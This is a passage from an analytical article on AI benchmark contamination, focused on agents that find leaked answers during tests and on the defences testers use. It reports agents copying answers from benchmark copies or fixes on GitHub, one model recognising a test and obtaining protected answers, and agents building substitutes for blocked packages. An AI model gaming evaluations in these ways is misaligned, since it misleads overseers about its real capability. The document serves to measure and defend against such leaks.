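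A developer could also train on the encoded test by treating the cache as a fixed input and adjusting the model until it produces the published answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that fine-tuning requires the whole sequence, but teaching the model only the answer does not. The encoded test would therefore protect mainly against accidental collection, as an encrypted file does. Its advantage over an encrypted file is that testers never have to decrypt it, so there are fewer plain copies that could leak.

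Agent benchmarks are a poor fit for this encoding, as the paper acknowledges, because the agent's actions change what it sees next. The benchmark makers could encode the first instruction, but not a database's response to a query the agent hasn't written yet. The plain-text answer can also reveal the task, since anyone who reads the SQL statement about experiment 105 can work out the instruction.

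### What outsiders can check

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified more than a year after its publication, even though the tasks were public. With a private test, only the owner and a few reviewers can look for faults, and users may mistake an error in the answer key for a weakness in the models.

MedPhysBench had this kind of fault. After the test runs, Nusrat read the professional report behind the shielding tasks and found that some of the tasks misstate one rule and leave another point open. Of the nine answers marked wrong across the four best models, four followed the report. Because the programs are public, another medical physicist could have found the fault without seeing any test items. In this respect, a public generator with a secret seed is clearly better than a fully private test.

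A language model can make a different mistake in each task it writes, so reading its prompts is not enough to find the faults. The benchmark's makers could publish a random sample of the tasks. Like the manual inspection of LifelongAgentBench, this could reveal a widespread fault but not isolated faults outside the sample. The makers should therefore also let independent experts read the remaining tasks in confidence, and publish each set of tasks when they retire it.

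## Leakage while the agent is working

Even if a task is not in the training data, an agent may find the answer during the test by looking on the web, in the project's history or in the files supplied with the task.

Let $u_t$ be the date on which the answer to task $t$ went online and $e$ the date of the test. For an agent with open web access, the answer is certain to be out of reach only if

$$e < u_t$$

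A task can leak to a working agent much sooner than it can leak through training. A leaked task affects training only when a developer builds or updates a model, but an agent with a search tool can find the task as soon as a search engine lists its page. Llama 3.1 is too old to have learned LifelongAgentBench's database tasks, but with a search tool it could find them on Hugging Face today.

### Finding the answer with a web search

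*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that search for part of a question and find a copy of the benchmark, with the correct answers, that a user has uploaded to Hugging Face. In one case, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research had already worked out its own answer. It compared this with the answer in the copy, then submitted the copy's answer.

Benchmark makers have little control over such copies. Two of the tests in the study, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 expert-written questions), require users to request access, but people had reposted both publicly, sometimes without the canary string.

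Three Perplexity agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 2% to 4% of GPQA questions and 1% of questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points, the overall HLE score would fall by only about half a point. The check counted only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name, so it missed answers on other sites.

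Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the retrieved text itself. They distinguish links that merely point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that reveal the answer. Only the last kind consistently helped the agent. The table shows how often Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, found such a page on six medical tests:

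| Test | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy when found | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| HLE, medical questions | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.6% |

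MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which exam-preparation sites and forums have copied for years. Even so, the leaks may have had little effect on the agent's score. The agent answered 90.2% of the questions correctly when its searches returned no suspicious links. If it would have done equally well on the 507 questions with leaked answers without seeing the leaks, they added only about 1 point to its score. The effect could be larger if those questions were harder.

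Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from HLE, where the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those without suspicious links. But it found the answers to only three questions, so without the leak its score would have been at most 2 points lower.

Commercial agents also find leaked answers. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked answers made little difference to its score. The share of questions with leaked answers is therefore a poor measure of how much leakage inflates a score.

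### The correction to Claude's BrowseComp score

BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark with encrypted answers, has 1,266 questions. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's results after improving its method of detecting leaks, as described in the changelog of the model's *System Card* (2026). In the main test, one agent coordinated several others that searched the web. The improved method flagged 11 questions that the agents had solved in unintended ways.

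Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The agents still solved eight of them, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In some cases, the model also recognised the test and obtained protected answers.

For a single agent, the check flagged three more solutions than before. Anthropic counted these as wrong without a second attempt, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If Anthropic had treated the 11 questions in the main test the same way, that score would have fallen to about 85.94%. This method assumes that the agent could not have solved any flagged question honestly, but it could have solved most of the 11.

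Anthropic made the same correction for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, again with 11 flagged questions in the main test. The model solved only five of them on the second attempt, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Leaks may help a weaker model more because it can solve fewer questions without them, but 11 questions are too few to establish this.

### Fixes on GitHub and in a project's history

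Leaks can have a much larger effect on coding benchmarks, because the tasks often come from bugs that developers have already fixed. The fix is public on GitHub, and sometimes it is also in the agent's environment. Some benchmarks supplied the project's whole version history, including the versions after the fix.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by Cursor of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. A language model read each run without knowing whether it had passed. It found that the agent had copied the fix from the web in 57% of the runs and from the project's history in 9%. Cursor then removed the history and restricted internet access:

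| Benchmark | Model | Open environment | Restricted environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

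The restrictions also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, was ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open environment but behind both in the restricted one.

According to the audit, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without the fix. Some of that drop may come from losing access to legitimate documentation. Jain notes that agents looked for fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, so the size of the effect also depends on the prompt.

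*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the same benchmark, reports a similar pattern. A leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The 114 it no longer solved are 15.6% of the original 731 tasks, close to the drop that Cursor measured.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Poolside, found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were open to leaks through the project's history or web search. An agent may also read a fix without needing it. VentureBeat reported that an audit by the company Datacurve found Claude Opus 4.6 had read the solution in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs reviewed. Yet Cursor's restrictions lowered that model's score by less than a point.

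### Solutions in the task description

An agent does not need to search for the solution if the instruction already contains it. This happens in SWE-bench because people who report a bug sometimes suggest a fix. In 2024, researchers found solutions in the bug report or its discussion for 37 of the 500 tasks (7.4%) in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Pro replaced raw bug reports with descriptions written by people, but these can leak too. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks whose instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests. They rewrote 18 and dropped four. One instruction for an email program named the function and block of code to change. The new version describes only the required behaviour, turning a decryption error into one of the program's own errors.

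Their rule was that an instruction must mention any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the reference solution produces it. To check a rewritten instruction, they gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution. They kept the rewritten instruction only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

This check shows that the instruction contains enough information, but not whether it gives away too much. Fixing one fault can also cause the other. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks mainly because the instructions left out something the tests required, but removed leaked details from only 18. Even experts found leaks hard to identify. Engineers rejected the initial warnings for 45 tasks, and 26 of those warnings were about leaked solutions.

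### Skill files that contain the answer

*SkillsBench* runs each task with and without its instruction documents, or skill files, to measure how much they help agents. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The comparison would be meaningless if a file contained the solution.

SkillsBench therefore allows a file to explain a class of problems but not to solve a particular one. Contributors must base the files on public material or earlier experience, independently of the benchmark. The instructions never name the relevant file, so the agent has to find it. An automated audit then rejects a submission if a skill file contains any of the following:

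- file names or paths that are specific to the task
- unexplained constants that fit only this task
- commands copied word for word from the reference solution
- the expected output

A skill file for the task about experiment 105 could explain how to update one row of a table and check that no others changed, but it could not contain the number 105 or the finished `UPDATE` statement. Submissions that pass this audit and three other automated checks receive at least 30 minutes of human review. Of 400 submissions, 87 remain in the benchmark.

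The audit covers the most obvious leaks, but a file can give away a solution without containing any of the items the audit checks for. For example, a task's verifier might accept only results that count missing readings as zero, even though the instruction does not mention this. A skill file with advice to count them as zero would reveal the crucial decision in ordinary language. Human reviewers might notice, but they would have to decide whether the advice is a general convention or fits only one task.

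On one task, about replaying a language model's cache, the files raised the success rate from 1.9% to 94.4%. SkillsBench examined the files for the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that useful ones often contained scripts with well-chosen settings and details of the file format that the verifier expected. Such content may be real expertise, but it is close to the kind of information the rules are meant to exclude.

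SkillsBench also rejects tasks where the skill files make no measurable difference. This filter probably raises the average gain, but it cannot remove leaky tasks, because a leaked answer makes a large difference. A better test would be to use the same file on a second task of the same kind, with different data and a different correct answer. The file should still help if it contains a general method, but not if it only leaks the first task's answer.

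### What the defences cost in realism

Testers can restrict what the agent can access or review its work afterwards. Most restrictions also remove something that a person doing the same job could use:

| Defence | What it stops | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | All web searches | Documentation, forums and package downloads |
| Blocked sites | Known copies of tasks and fixes | Everything else on those sites |
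| A fixed collection of pages | Answers outside the collection | Current information and the variety of the web |
| History up to the bug report only | Fixes in later versions | Almost nothing a developer had at the time |
| No history | Fixes in any version | The record of why earlier code changed |
| Log review | Nothing during the run | Nothing |

Trimming the history reduces realism the least of these methods. Epoch AI deletes only the versions from after the bug report, and the software company Superconductor also keeps the earlier history. CAIS and Cursor instead give the agent a single version and restore the full history for scoring. This is safer if trimming might miss something, but the agent can't check when a fault first appeared.

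Closing the network is more disruptive, because agents may need to download packages. Cursor still lets them do so from approved sites. Dan and colleagues allow no connection except to the model itself, and found that some agents then made substitutes for packages they could not download. They therefore apply each agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the environment before testing them, so that anything the agent altered elsewhere does not affect the tests.

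A test of web search cannot cut off internet access. Blocking sites that host the benchmark is the mildest option, but new copies can appear anywhere, so testers have to keep updating the list. Han and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages from before the benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, but the filter also removed useful newer pages, so leaked answers explain at most part of the drop.

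Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same fixed collection of pages. This makes results easier to compare, but the collection must exclude the pages used to write the questions. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

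Log review leaves the agent free to work normally, but it can miss leaks. For HLE, Anthropic blocked a list of sites and had a language model read every transcript. People checked the flagged cases, and Anthropic counted answers with confirmed leaks as wrong. An improved version of this review later found three cases that the first had missed, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. On Medbullets, Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the answers that people had labeled as leaked.

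Simple text comparison is weaker still because, like searches of training data, it can rule out only fairly exact copies. *Agent2World* (2025), which describes agents that write simulation programs, searched the pages its agents had retrieved for any run of ten words from the reference solutions and found none. Outsiders often cannot run even this check on commercial agents, because many show only a final summary and a list of links.

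The right restrictions depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug has done the job well, so an employer may want an agent that does the same. But the score is then weak evidence of how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed. Jain prefers tasks from private code because agents can then use their normal tools without finding the solution online.

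### Which of these leaks regeneration stops

Newly written tasks can keep agents from looking up the answers. If a language model invents a table and a request, no web page contains the answer and no later version of a project contains the fix. New tasks written by people work too. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks agents to add features to real projects but does not take its tasks from existing solutions. The protection ends after someone publishes the tasks, almost immediately for agents with web access.

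Regeneration is harder for tests of web search, because the answers have to be on the web already. LiveBrowseComp uses facts from the last 90 days, which models are unlikely to know from training. The Decoder reports that models scored 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp, although people found the two about equally hard. The gap may exist mainly because models already knew many of the older facts in BrowseComp. Leaked answers on the web probably explain little of it, since Anthropic found few of them on BrowseComp.

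Regenerating tasks does not stop leaks that come from how the tasks are made. A generator can put a hint in every new instruction, like the one in the LifelongAgentBench task whose wording pointed to a subquery. If the pipeline leaves reference solutions where agents can read them, it will do so again with the next set. A skill file written for one task may also reveal how to solve the next one if only the values change. The makers have to repeat these checks for every new set, as they do the checks for wrong answers.

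New tasks can leak through the test itself. An agent's search queries may reveal parts of a private question to the search provider. Wang and colleagues recommend releasing full logs so that outsiders can check for leaks, but Han and colleagues warn that published logs can spread the tasks further. Confidential review of the logs, as with private test sets, would allow these checks without publishing the tasks.
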